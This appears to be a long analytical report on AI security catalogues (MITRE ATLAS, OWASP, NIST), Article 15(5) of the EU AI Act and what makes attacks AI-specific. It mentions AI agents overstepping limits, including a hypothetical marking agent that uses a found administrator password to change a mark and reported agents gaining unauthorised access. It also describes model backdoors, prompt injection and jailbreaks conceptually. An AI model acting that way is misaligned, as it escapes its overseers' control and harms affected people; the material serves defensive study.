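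ATLAS has grown quickly. Version 5.0.0 of its data, from September 2025, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives a more recent count of 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, in which case the comparable earlier figure is 112 (66 + 46). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. A team that uses ATLAS should therefore record which release it used.

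Much of ATLAS's growth concerns agents. In September 2025, MITRE and the security company Zenity added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory, discovering which tools it can call, stealing credentials from its configuration and sending data out through its tools. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The first update of 2026 added AI Service API, which Zenity describes as a way for attackers to hide their operations by using AI services that agents already depend on. Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* lists another 2026 addition, harvesting credentials from an agent's tools. It also lists AI Agent Clickbait, in which a web page or document lures an agent into following harmful instructions that look like part of its task. An unsigned reference page, *MITRE ATLAS*, dates two more additions to February 2026: publishing a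 poisoned tool for agents, and using an agent's tools to break out of its isolated environment.

MITRE relies on outsiders for much of this material. Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Lloyds Banking Group, for contributing to the phase of work that ended in April 2026. Attacks that such companies encounter are probably more likely to be included in ATLAS than attacks on a small charity's chatbot.

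### Do attacks on models have phases?

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) questions whether ATT&CK's structure suits AI. In a typical espionage campaign, intruders get into a network, establish a presence and avoid detection before they pursue their goal. Many attacks on models need few of these steps. Someone who types a prompt injection into a public chatbot needs no unauthorised access, and the fraudster with the padded invoice only has to send an email. Most of the tactics that ATLAS inherited from ATT&CK do not apply to either attack.

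Ee and colleagues explain that ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order and that an attacker can skip any of them, so ATLAS can still record a one-step attack under a single tactic. Their criticism of the labels is stronger. A machine-learning engineer worried about poisoned data has to look for it under headings that MITRE wrote for network break-ins. Ee and colleagues proposed adding tactics that such an engineer would recognise, including "Compromise Training Pipeline" and "Bypass Guardrails".

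They also warned that their point about build-up might not last, since future attacks could be much more complex. This seems to have happened with agents. An attacker can now discover an agent's configuration, steal its credentials, plant instructions in its memory and finally send data out through its tools, much as in an ordinary intrusion. The phases therefore fit attacks on agents much better than attacks on a spam filter.

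MITRE seems to have extended the inherited structure without rebuilding it, since ATLAS has about as many tactics as it had in 2021. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April reports that it split ATT&CK's "Defense Evasion" tactic into new tactics. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) reports that MITRE expanded ATT&CK in October to include prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents. A security team could now record the same injected email in either ATLAS or ATT&CK.

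### One attack in every catalogue: a tampered model from a public hub

Suppose the company with the fraud filter replaces it. An engineer downloads a pre-trained language model from a public hub where anyone can upload models, and fine-tunes it on the company's old email. The copy she chose came from an attacker. He had altered the weights of a popular model so that it treats any message containing a certain odd phrase as harmless, then uploaded it under a similar name. Months later, he sends the company a fake invoice containing the phrase.

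The ATLAS names below follow the comparison in *Securing AI Systems*, and later releases may word them differently.

| Catalogue | Entries for the altered weights | If the file also contains malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP machine learning list | AI supply chain attacks; transfer learning attacks; model poisoning | AI supply chain attacks |
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Supply Chain; Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
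| NIST AI 100-2 | Model poisoning, as a supply chain attack (NISTAML.051) and as an integrity violation (NISTAML.026); possibly backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Disputed |
| MITRE ATLAS | Poison ML Model; Publish Poisoned Models; ML Supply Chain Compromise: Model | Inject Payload; Unsafe ML Artifacts |

No catalogue has exactly one entry for this attack. OWASP's entries overlap because some describe the route of attack and others the damage. In NIST's taxonomy, the right class depends partly on how the attacker made the backdoor. If he trained the model on poisoned examples, backdoor poisoning applies as well, but the company can't easily tell from the file whether he did. ATLAS has separate entries for successive steps: poisoning a model, publishing it and getting it into the company's supply chain. *Securing AI Systems* matches model poisoning with a fourth ATLAS technique, publishing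 poisoned datasets, but that technique doesn't apply here because the attacker published a model, not a dataset.

The engineer would learn something different from each catalogue. Reading the OWASP lists would remind her to treat the hub as a supplier and to ask who uploaded the model. That might prevent the attack, but it would not help her much if the model were already in use.

With NIST's criteria, she could work out what the attacker can still do. He had full control of the model before she downloaded it, and he can still send it emails. But he hasn't seen the weights since she fine-tuned them, so neither of them can be certain whether his backdoor survived. She should test the fine-tuned model as well as the original download. Through NIST's index, she can also find a discussion of the countermeasures for each class and their limitations.

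ATLAS would help her find where the company could have interrupted the attack. The company could have checked the uploader's name and the file against the original developer's before downloading, or allowed only models from an approved list. She could also look up each technique's maturity level and read the case studies to see how similar attacks worked.

A model file can also contain code that runs when someone loads it. *Securing AI Systems* treats this as a separate attack, code injection, and finds no counterpart in NIST's taxonomy. The lack of a counterpart is debatable, because Vassilev and colleagues mention malicious code added by suppliers in their description of model poisoning. The company needs to consider both altered weights and malicious code, since a scan for the code will not find altered weights, and tests of the model's answers may not reveal the code.

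### What a team can conclude from an entry

A taxonomy is most useful when people need to compare claims. If several suppliers report that they tested for data poisoning, a customer can ask which NIST classes they tested, and should then be able to tell whether they mean the same thing. The customer would still need to ask how thorough the tests were. For model poisoning, the contract should cite all three numbers or, better, describe the attack in words.

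A knowledge base is better than a taxonomy for settling whether an attack is more than theoretical. If a manager doubts that anyone would poison a model, a poisoning technique at the Realized level is proof that someone has. But the level doesn't show how common a technique is. A Realized technique may be rare, since a single incident is enough for that level, and attackers may often use a Feasible technique without being caught.

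Neither kind of catalogue gives the probability of an attack on a particular system. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in every thousand models on a hub is tampered with, and that two companies choose models at random and check nothing. If one company downloads a single model in a year, its chance of getting a tampered one is 0.1 per cent. If the other downloads 200, its chance of getting at least one is

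1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or about 18 per cent. Both companies would find the same entries in NIST's taxonomy and the same maturity levels in ATLAS. To estimate their own risk, they would need to know how many models on the hub are bad, how many they download and how often their checks catch a bad one. Case studies can't supply the first figure, because they describe attacks that came to light and don't count the models that were safe. The other two figures can come only from the companies themselves. Vassilev and colleagues likewise decline to recommend how much risk to accept, because the answer depends on the application.

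## What Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act names and leaves open

Unlike the voluntary catalogues from OWASP, NIST and MITRE, the list of attacks in Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act is part of a binding law. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which are systems for one of the Act's listed uses, for example in education, employment or law enforcement, and systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The email filter that looks for fraudulent invoices is in neither group, so the company that runs it can treat the list as advice.

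Suppose instead that a software company sells a system that marks students' essays, and a private college uses it in exams. Evaluating what students have learnt is one of the listed uses. The Act calls the software company the provider, because it develops the system and markets it under its own name. It calls the college the deployer, because the college uses the system under its own authority. Article 15 sets requirements for the system, and Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting them.

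### The wording, sentence by sentence

The European Commission's web page *Article 15* gives the official text and a short summary. Paragraph 5 has three sentences.

The first subparagraph of Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" through weaknesses in the system. It sets the result the provider must achieve without naming any particular attack. A student who makes an essay-marking system pass every essay alters its outputs, whatever method he uses.

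The second sentence requires the technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Unfair treatment of a student therefore matters more directly here than the provider's lost sales if a competitor copies its model. It is hard to settle how much security is "appropriate", but a draft European standard, prEN 18282, should help.

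The third sentence concerns "AI specific vulnerabilities", roughly those that exist because the system contains a model. Solutions for these must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five items.

| Item | How the Act explains it | Example in the marking system | A related case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulation of the training data set | Someone adds essays with false marks to the training data | Someone plants a false document in a collection that the finished system searches |
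| Model poisoning | Manipulation of pre-trained components used in training | The provider fine-tunes a model that contains a backdoor | An intruder alters the weights after training |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs that somebody designs to make the model err | A student adds phrases that raise the mark | An instruction in an essay triggers an unwanted action but no wrong mark |
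| Confidentiality attacks | No explanation | Someone uses queries to recover essays from the training data | Someone copies essays from an ordinary database |
| Model flaws | No explanation | Unclear | Unclear |

Even where Article 15(5) explains a term, the explanation can leave out relevant cases. It describes model poisoning as an attack on pre-trained components "used in training", but many providers take a finished language model and write instructions for it without training anything. If somebody tampered with that model beforehand, the description does not strictly fit, although the wider meaning that researchers give the term would include this case. The first sentence of Article 15(5) still covers it if the tampering alters the system's outputs.

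Confidentiality attacks have the opposite problem, because the third sentence of Article 15(5) includes them but the first hardly does. A student who works out that a certain person's essay was in the training data has not altered the system's use, outputs or performance, at least on a natural reading. Recital 76 helps because it refers both to attempts to alter a system's behaviour and to attempts to compromise its security properties, which would include confidentiality. Recitals, the explanations at the start of an EU law, are not strictly binding, but according to Nolte and colleagues they have been highly authoritative in the case law of the EU's Court of Justice.

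The verbs in Article 15(5) also matter because they cover more than prevention. A provider that blocks suspicious essays also needs some way to notice an essay that got through, correct the mark and repair the weakness, unless it can show that such measures would not be appropriate.

### Is the list exhaustive?

The list in Article 15(5) is probably not exhaustive. Nolte and colleagues call it non-exhaustive, and the wording supports them. The provision's first sentence covers all system vulnerabilities, and AI-specific vulnerabilities are only a subset of these. Under the third sentence, the solutions "shall include" certain measures, and "include" normally introduces a minimum. Recital 76 adds attacks on a system's other digital assets and on the ordinary computers and networks it runs on. The European Commission's summary also introduces the attacks with "including" and omits model flaws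 altogether, though the Commission warns that its summaries are not binding.

A provider's lawyer could still argue that dealing with all five items meets the provider's specific duty. The third sentence is the only one written for AI-specific vulnerabilities, and lawyers commonly let a specific rule prevail over a general one. Recital 76 introduces its examples with "such as" and the article does not, which suggests that the article's list was meant to be closed. A recital cannot add a duty that the article lacks. Because breaches can lead to fines, a provider should also be able to find out in advance what the law requires.

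This is a reasonable reading of the third sentence, although the word "include" counts against it. But it doesn't override the first sentence. Suppose an attacker steals a password from one of the provider's engineers and lowers the pass mark. The attacker has altered the system's outputs by exploiting a weakness in its access controls, without poisoning data, crafting an input for the model or exploiting a flaw in the model. A specific rule overrides a general one only when the two conflict, and here the provider can obey both.

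"Model flaws", the fifth item on the list, could be read broadly enough to cover any remaining attack on the model itself. That reading would make the list complete for attacks on the model, but it wouldn't help the provider, who would still have to deal with every such attack that the other four items leave out.

Article 15(5) requires measures against the five items only "where appropriate", so a provider may not need to address all of them. For example, a provider whose own staff wrote and marked every training essay may need to do little about poisoning by outsiders. But it can be sure of that only if it knows where its data came from, so it cannot decide from the list alone which items to skip.

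Nolte and colleagues also conclude from the third sentence that a provider must assess each component individually and then combine the results. This is sensible, but the first sentence is about the system, and combining the results could miss an attack that depends on how the components interact. Hernan and colleagues described this danger for ordinary software.

### Model flaws, organisational measures and accidents

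"Model flaws" is the vaguest of the five items. Nolte and colleagues find no established counterpart for it in machine-learning research. In software, a flaw is often a bug, typically caused by human error in the code. It is an odd entry in a list of things to detect and respond to, because a flaw isn't an attack. The other four items are attacks that can succeed even against a model that works properly.

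Suppose the marking model has learnt to give longer essays higher marks, because the long essays in its training data happened to be better. A student repeats himself for two pages and gains a grade. If "model flaws" means coding errors, the term doesn't cover this case, since nobody made a mistake in the code. Nolte and colleagues propose that it should mean flaws that enable someone to exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities, which would cover it. Their definition suits the context better, but it is extremely broad. If a vulnerability is any property that an attacker can exploit, nearly every vulnerability of the model is also a model flaw. A provider would therefore have to search its own system for exploitable properties, which is threat modelling.

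It is also unclear, according to Nolte and colleagues, whether the AI Act requires providers to take organisational measures against attacks. Article 15(4), on robustness, requires "technical and organisational measures", but Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. Other EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the NIS 2 Directive on cybersecurity, explicitly require both kinds of measures for security.

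Many good defences are organisational, such as a rule that no employee may change the pass mark alone or that engineers may download models only from approved suppliers. Paragraph 5 doesn't mention such rules, but a provider would be wrong to leave them out, because the first sentence requires resilience without restricting how providers achieve it. Deployers have a clearer duty, because Article 26(1) requires them to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. The college might therefore have to introduce a rule about pass marks if the provider's instructions call for one.

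The division between the two paragraphs is debatable. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 does not separate the two, and its definition of a cyber threat includes harmful events that nobody intended. Nolte and colleagues call the AI Act's division artificial and trace it to the drafting process. EU ethics guidelines from 2019 and a white paper from 2020 treated resistance to attack as part of robustness, but the Commission's first draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act can count towards the cybersecurity that Article 15 requires. Such a certificate may therefore rest on a broader concept of cybersecurity than paragraph 5 does.

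The split will be familiar to threat modellers, who distinguish threats from accidents by whether an actor is behind them. In practice the same failure can fall under either paragraph. For example, the provider may see a blurred page that the model has misread. If the college's new scanner blurred it, paragraph 4 applies. If a student smudged it on purpose after discovering that blurred pages get better marks, paragraph 5 applies.

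The wording also sets different levels of resilience. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the robustness duty is stricter, perhaps because a provider has more control over errors than over the behaviour of outsiders. Designing a system around this difference would be unwise, since the provider may not know which paragraph applies until it has found out whether an error or an attack caused the failure.

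### Who is an "unauthorised third party"?

The Act does not define "unauthorised third parties". Recital 76 refers to "malicious third parties", and Nolte and colleagues at one point quote that wording as if it came from paragraph 5. The two adjectives describe different people, since "unauthorised" can include a curious user who means no harm and exclude a dishonest employee who has all the authorisation she needs.

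A student who pays the college's fees and has an account types a jailbreak prompt, and the model reveals the marking scheme. If "authorised" means having permission to use the system, the student is authorised and the first sentence of Article 15(5) does not apply to him. If it means having permission for what he did, he is unauthorised. The second reading is much better, because the third sentence lists adversarial examples, which often come from people who are allowed to submit inputs. The first reading would leave a good part of that list outside the general duty. The student is also plausibly a third party, despite his contract with the college, since he is neither the provider nor the deployer. Nolte and colleagues likewise place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness.

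The answer could change if the paying user were the college. If its director jailbreaks the system to make it mark down certain political opinions, he acts for the deployer, and the deployer is hard to describe as an unauthorised third party. His conduct would more naturally count as a breach of the deployer's duty to follow the instructions for use.

The attacker may be an employee of the deployer, such as a college exam administrator who uses the override button to raise a friend's mark. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to override the system's output, so she is abusing a permission, not exploiting a vulnerability in the model. Article 15(5) hardly covers this, and the obvious remedy is organisational, such as requiring a second signature for every changed mark.

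Now suppose she slips essays with false marks into the data the college sends to the provider for retraining. Nobody authorised that, and she may well be a third party from the provider's point of view. Whether she is one matters less here, because the third sentence covers attacks on training data without specifying who carries them out. The provider should therefore consider insiders, including its own staff, when it looks for poisoning threats.

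**An AI agent that exceeds its own permissions.** The provider turns the marking system into an agent that can also read student records. While marking, the agent comes across an administrator's password in a file and uses it to change a mark from the previous year. No outsider is involved. A "party" in law is normally a person or an organisation, and the agent is the system that has to be resilient, so it can hardly count as a third party. Paragraph 4 fits better because it covers faults within the system, including those due to its interaction with people or other systems, and also requires organisational measures.

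If the agent changed the mark because a student had put an instruction in his essay, the student is the third party and paragraph 5 applies. The case is harder if the student's study assistant, an agent from another company, manipulates the marking system without the student asking it to. The student made no "attempt" in the ordinary sense, and the assistant is not a party. Paragraph 4 is again the safer basis, because it covers interaction with other systems. The Act's division works if a person is behind every deliberate act, which is no longer safe to assume with agents.

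Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, make a similar criticism of the Act as a whole. They say it assumes that systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once in use, and that this assumption becomes unreliable with agents. They also say that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, and that most agents count as AI systems but not necessarily as high-risk ones. In one of their examples, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude ran an office vending machine, and employees prompted it into steep discounts and exploited its pricing. The employees had permission to talk to the agent, much as the student has permission to submit an essay. But the Act does not class running a vending machine as a high-risk use, so Article 15 would not apply however easily people could manipulate the agent.

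### Where prompt injection could fit

Article 15(5) does not name prompt injection, which OWASP ranks first among the risks to language-model applications. The timing may explain this. Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* that the EU published its proposal before the breakthrough of conversational language models in 2022 and revised it afterwards.

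If a student's essay contains a hidden instruction to award full marks, the closest item in Article 15(5) is "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The system's purpose is to mark essays correctly, so full marks for a bad essay is an incorrect result. This answers the objection that the model makes no mistake because it follows an instruction, as its developers trained it to do. NIST puts evasion and prompt injection in different classes, but a court would not have to adopt those classes if, as Nolte and colleagues assume, legal terms need not follow technical usage.

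A prompt injection that extracts hidden instructions or another student's essay is a confidentiality attack. One that makes an agent cancel a rival's exam registration is harder to classify, because it need not produce a wrong mark or reveal a secret. It could count as exploiting a model flaw, if that term is read broadly, since the model fails to keep instructions apart from the text it is supposed to mark. The first sentence of Article 15(5) covers it more simply, because the attacker alters the system's use. A provider whose system reads text from outsiders therefore has no good reason to leave prompt injection out of its threat model.

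Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues propose documenting the work in an assurance argument, a structured set of claims with the evidence for each and any counterclaims. They start from the duty in Article 15(5) and address one family of attacks, in which certain characters in a prompt make a model produce profanity or leak its hidden instructions. They consider three defences: using a simple filter to reject prompts with suspicious characters, tuning that filter by testing how particular character combinations affect the engineers' own model, and retraining the model, which is more robust but costly.

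The study is unfinished, and it assumes without giving legal reasons that paragraph 5 covers such prompts. It also shows how narrow such an argument can be. A filter for unusual characters would not stop an attack written as a plain English sentence in an essay, so the marking system's provider would need separate evidence for that attack.

### When the duties begin, and what changed in 2026

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws listed in Annex I from 2 August 2028. No court can yet have applied Article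 15 as a binding duty, so interpretations of paragraph 5 remain untested.

The Omnibus changes which systems Article 15 covers and how some providers can prove that they comply, but it does not change the article's wording.

The most important limit is that a system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. A recital explains that once one unit has been lawfully sold, this exemption also covers further units of the same type and model. If the provider sells its first copy of the marking system in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies in 2029 without meeting Article 15. It is hard to say what counts as a significant change in software that its developers keep updating. For example, it is unclear whether retraining the marking model on new essays would be one. Providers and deployers of high-risk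 systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Part of Article 15 may not apply to some regulated products. The Commission can limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where another product law gives equal or better protection, and it must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. Machinery moves out of the main regime altogether, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

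Under a new paragraph in Article 42, a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements. According to a recital, this holds only to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. A declaration that covers only passwords and software updates would therefore not show that the provider has done enough about poisoned training data.

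### The separate duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning very capable models whose effects could reach across the EU's market or society, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". It doesn't list attacks as Article 15(5) does, but Recital 115 mentions accidental leaks of the model, unauthorised releases, theft and the circumvention of safety measures. Jailbreaks therefore fit more easily here than under Article 15(5). Nolte and colleagues find no equivalent duty of robustness against accidental failures for these models, and providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no cybersecurity duty under the Act's rules for models. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, and Gardhouse and colleagues report that it calls for extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks.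 If the marking system runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's developer must comply with Article 55, while the software company remains responsible for the marking system under Article 15.

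## What makes an attack specific to AI

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires particular measures against "AI specific vulnerabilities" but doesn't define the term. Engineers also need to distinguish these vulnerabilities from ordinary ones, because the difference affects who can fix a problem and how. A system administrator can repair a server that allows unauthorised access, but fixing a filter that accepts padded invoices may require new training data. People usually cite five differences between attacks on models and ordinary cyberattacks, most of which are differences of degree.

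### Five differences from ordinary attacks

**The flaw lies in learned behaviour.** There may be no faulty line of code to correct. The email filter learned in training to count harmless words in a message's favour. No programmer wrote that rule, and it is spread across many of the numbers that training set. The company can retrain the filter on padded invoices, but that changes many numbers at once, so engineers have to recheck messages that the filter used to handle well. Ordinary software can also be weak without a coding error, for instance if a password reset requires only the user's birthday, but its designers can find that rule and replace it.

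**An attacker may need only the access every user has.** Foundjem and colleagues describe attackers who, as legitimate users, query a model's public interface and study the answers. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier adds in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2023) that this is much safer for an attacker than breaking into a network. Some older attacks also use a permitted interface. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can neutralise those commands because SQL has a fixed grammar, whereas the padded invoice is a valid email.

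**Success is statistical.** A conventional exploit that works on one copy of a program usually works on every identical copy. A prompt injection may succeed once and fail the next time, because many language models choose their words partly at random. A low success rate is little protection when attempts are cheap. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50 works is

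1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If an injection succeeds 2 per cent of the time, a tester who tries it ten times has an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing no success, and may wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

Attacks can also transfer between models. The attacker crafts an input that fools a substitute model on his own computer, then sends it to the target. This can work because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to pick up similar patterns, even if they share no code. Transfer is unreliable, and published results for attacks made without access to the target's internals can be too optimistic. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that earlier studies had claimed success rates above 95 per cent with fewer than 1,000 queries, but that such attacks were less effective when run directly on commercial cloud services.

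**Language models receive instructions and data in one channel.** A conventional program can send a command to a database and pass the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. An application built on a language model puts the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved document into one sequence of text. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to respect the marks. A trained model usually does so, but not always, and an attacker can look for wording that makes it ignore them.

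**Training data makes outsiders part of the supply chain.** A software company normally chooses its suppliers, but a model's suppliers include anyone whose text or pictures end up in its training data. A company that retrains its mail filter on incoming mail, for example, gets some of its training data from fraudsters. Open-source software also has contributors its users never meet, but a maintainer can read a proposed code change and work out what it does. Someone who reads a fake invoice learns very little about how training on it will change the filter.

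Foundjem and colleagues suggest that attacks on AI also differ because they require knowledge of data science as well as skill in exploiting software. That is true of many attacks in research papers, but not of prompt injection, which can be a plain English sentence.

### The replacement test

To decide whether a vulnerability is AI-specific, Nolte and colleagues propose imagining that the AI model is replaced with a non-AI model. If the replacement would eliminate the vulnerability, it is AI-specific. They define a non-AI model as one that cannot infer its outputs, such as a program that follows rules written by human experts. A program that works out its own rules from data still counts as AI.

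The table applies the test to six cases.

| Case | After a rule-based program replaces the model | Is it AI-specific? |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker changes how a car reads a road sign | That sticker probably stops working, but another might work | Yes, if the question concerns that sticker |
| A model file contains malicious code | The risk remains if the rules arrive in the same type of file | Unclear |
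| Someone copies the weights from a badly configured server | The server still lets strangers copy files | No |
| A web page contains a hidden instruction | The program has no ability to follow an instruction in English | Yes |
| Bit-flips in memory alter the weights | The memory is still faulty, and bit-flips can alter the rules | No |
| Someone sends queries to run up computing costs | Each query costs much less, but a flood of them may still be expensive | Unclear |

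The copied weights are a clear case because the asset is an AI model but the vulnerability is a server setting. The bit-flips are also a fairly clear case. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change from 0 to 1 or back. The fault is in the hardware, whatever the memory contains. *Securing AI Systems* includes both Rowhammer and malicious code in model files among eleven attacks that it presents as unique to AI. A guide for model owners has good reason to cover both, but calling them unique to AI is too strong.

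Schneier mentions a stop sign that a recognition system read as a 45 mph speed limit because of a few stickers that resembled smudges. This attack is hard to classify as either specific to AI or conventional. A program that looks for red octagons would probably ignore the smudges, but someone could fool it by covering the sign's corners. Replacing the model therefore removes the vulnerability to smudges but leaves the broader one, that people can make the car misread signs by altering them. Schneier also imagines an intruder who swaps the labels "stop" and "45" in the software. The car would make the same mistake, but this is a conventional problem because a rule-based reader would be just as exposed.

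Whether malicious code in a model file is specific to AI depends on what we imagine replacing the model with. The vulnerability disappears if the replacement is a set of rules in the main program, because there is no separate file to load, but it remains if the rules arrive in a file of the same format from the same public hub. Replacing the model makes the cost attack less serious but doesn't eliminate it, since even a simple web search can be expensive if enough people send difficult queries.

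### What a better test would need

A better test would first state the vulnerability precisely, because the answer for "can misread altered signs" differs from the answer for "misreads signs with these smudges". It would also change only the model and keep everything else the same, including the file format, server, permissions and tools. Malicious code in a model file would then count as a conventional attack, because the danger comes from loading an untrusted file that can run code.

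The test would also have to work where the model has no substitute. Nobody can write a set of rules that holds a conversation as a language model does, so it is hard to imagine the same product without the model. The test could instead ask whether an attack depends on how the model learns or on how it turns inputs into outputs. Hidden instructions depend on the model in this way, as do queries written to provoke unusually long reasoning. A flood of ordinary queries depends mainly on the owner's failure to limit spending. This version separates the two kinds of cost attack but leaves borderline cases. Rowhammer, for instance, exploits a hardware fault, but an attacker might study the model to choose which weights to change.

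MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of software and hardware weakness, has a category for weaknesses that are "uniquely applicable" to AI.

MITRE places adversarial inputs to automated recognition systems, such as the sticker, in this category. But people can also design inputs to fool a recognition system made of hand-written rules, so "uniquely" is debatable here as well.

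### Do real attackers target the model?

Some security experts object that defenders should worry less about models because attackers mostly use conventional methods. Schneier made this argument in the original 2020 version of his essay by comparing AI with cryptography. Researchers have broken many ciphers in theory, but attackers usually target the software, computers and people around the cipher instead. Similarly, he argued, someone who could copy a model with carefully constructed queries could more easily hack the computer that stores it. He still wants better security for models, partly because attacks through the permitted interface could reach more victims than hacking one computer at a time.

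*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked for signs that criminals use gradients to attack models, as many research attacks do. A gradient shows how a model's output would change with each small change to the input, so an attacker can use it to find the most effective changes. A search of the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports, returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

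They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. The team went through about 4,600 of them before they had 100 that could be adversarial examples. The tricks were simple. Among these pages, 25 changed the style of a company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 cropped the image. The team concluded that the attackers probably hadn't used gradients to make these pages, but they couldn't be certain. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their 2023 conference slides, in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

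The sample was also limited to pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have excluded any page that a criminal had optimised well enough to be classified as harmless with high confidence.

The better argument for expecting simple methods is that they save attackers time and labour. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 competition in which four teams got ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winning team needed only 320 queries, but it had two members and finished on day 42, partly because they waited to see how others did. A contestant working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. A criminal would probably prefer the quicker method. Real products also make careful optimisation harder. Facebook checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity before its content classifiers matter, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which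 check stopped him.

Blurring a logo to fool an image classifier is still an attack on the model. The phishing study supports the claim that criminals use simple methods, but it doesn't show that they avoid attacking models. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that instead of computing gradients, an attacker could make random changes and keep the best ones. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detection systems, but still treats blind changes to the traffic as practical.

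Other evidence gives the objection more support. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concludes that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than conventional ones. Foundjem and colleagues found that the most frequent vulnerabilities in machine-learning code repositories were denial of service, poor input validation and buffer overflows, all familiar from ordinary software. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks reported as real, mostly from ATLAS, and questions how much risk they demonstrate. In some cases, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it.

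### Incident evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence is thin. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of attacks on AI agents should contain. They write that there are relatively few documented incidents in operation and that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers. They cite the work by Apruzzese and colleagues and a 2024 study for that preference, so the paper provides no new evidence of what attackers did in 2026.

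Pustozerova and colleagues report a growing number of AI incidents, many of which involve language models and agents. They also list published vulnerabilities in agents, including EchoLeak from 2025 and ShareLeak, a 2026 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. A published vulnerability proves that a product had a weakness, but not that a criminal used it. They also mention incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The agents were the attackers, so these incidents reveal little about how criminals attack AI products.

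The AI Incident Database has grown too. As of March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). That is more than three times as many reports as when Apruzzese and colleagues searched it, but the database covers harms of every kind, so its growth could have little to do with attacks.

The counts are weak evidence, so the argument about attackers' effort deserves more weight, and prompt injection changes that argument. Apruzzese and colleagues based their case on classifiers, where a sophisticated attack takes expertise and time. A prompt injection may take only a hidden sentence in a place where the model will read it. If attackers choose the easiest method that works, they have good reason to use prompt injection wherever a model has access to something valuable. The objection therefore supports securing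 servers and passwords first, but it doesn't justify ignoring what a model reads.

### How far CVE and CWE fit

Security teams track known flaws in products through Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw its own number. The chip maker NVIDIA argues that individual models usually shouldn't get CVE numbers, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load them. The CVE Board's AI working group takes a similar view, according to the board's minutes, and has drafted guidance on when flaws such as prompt injection should get a number.

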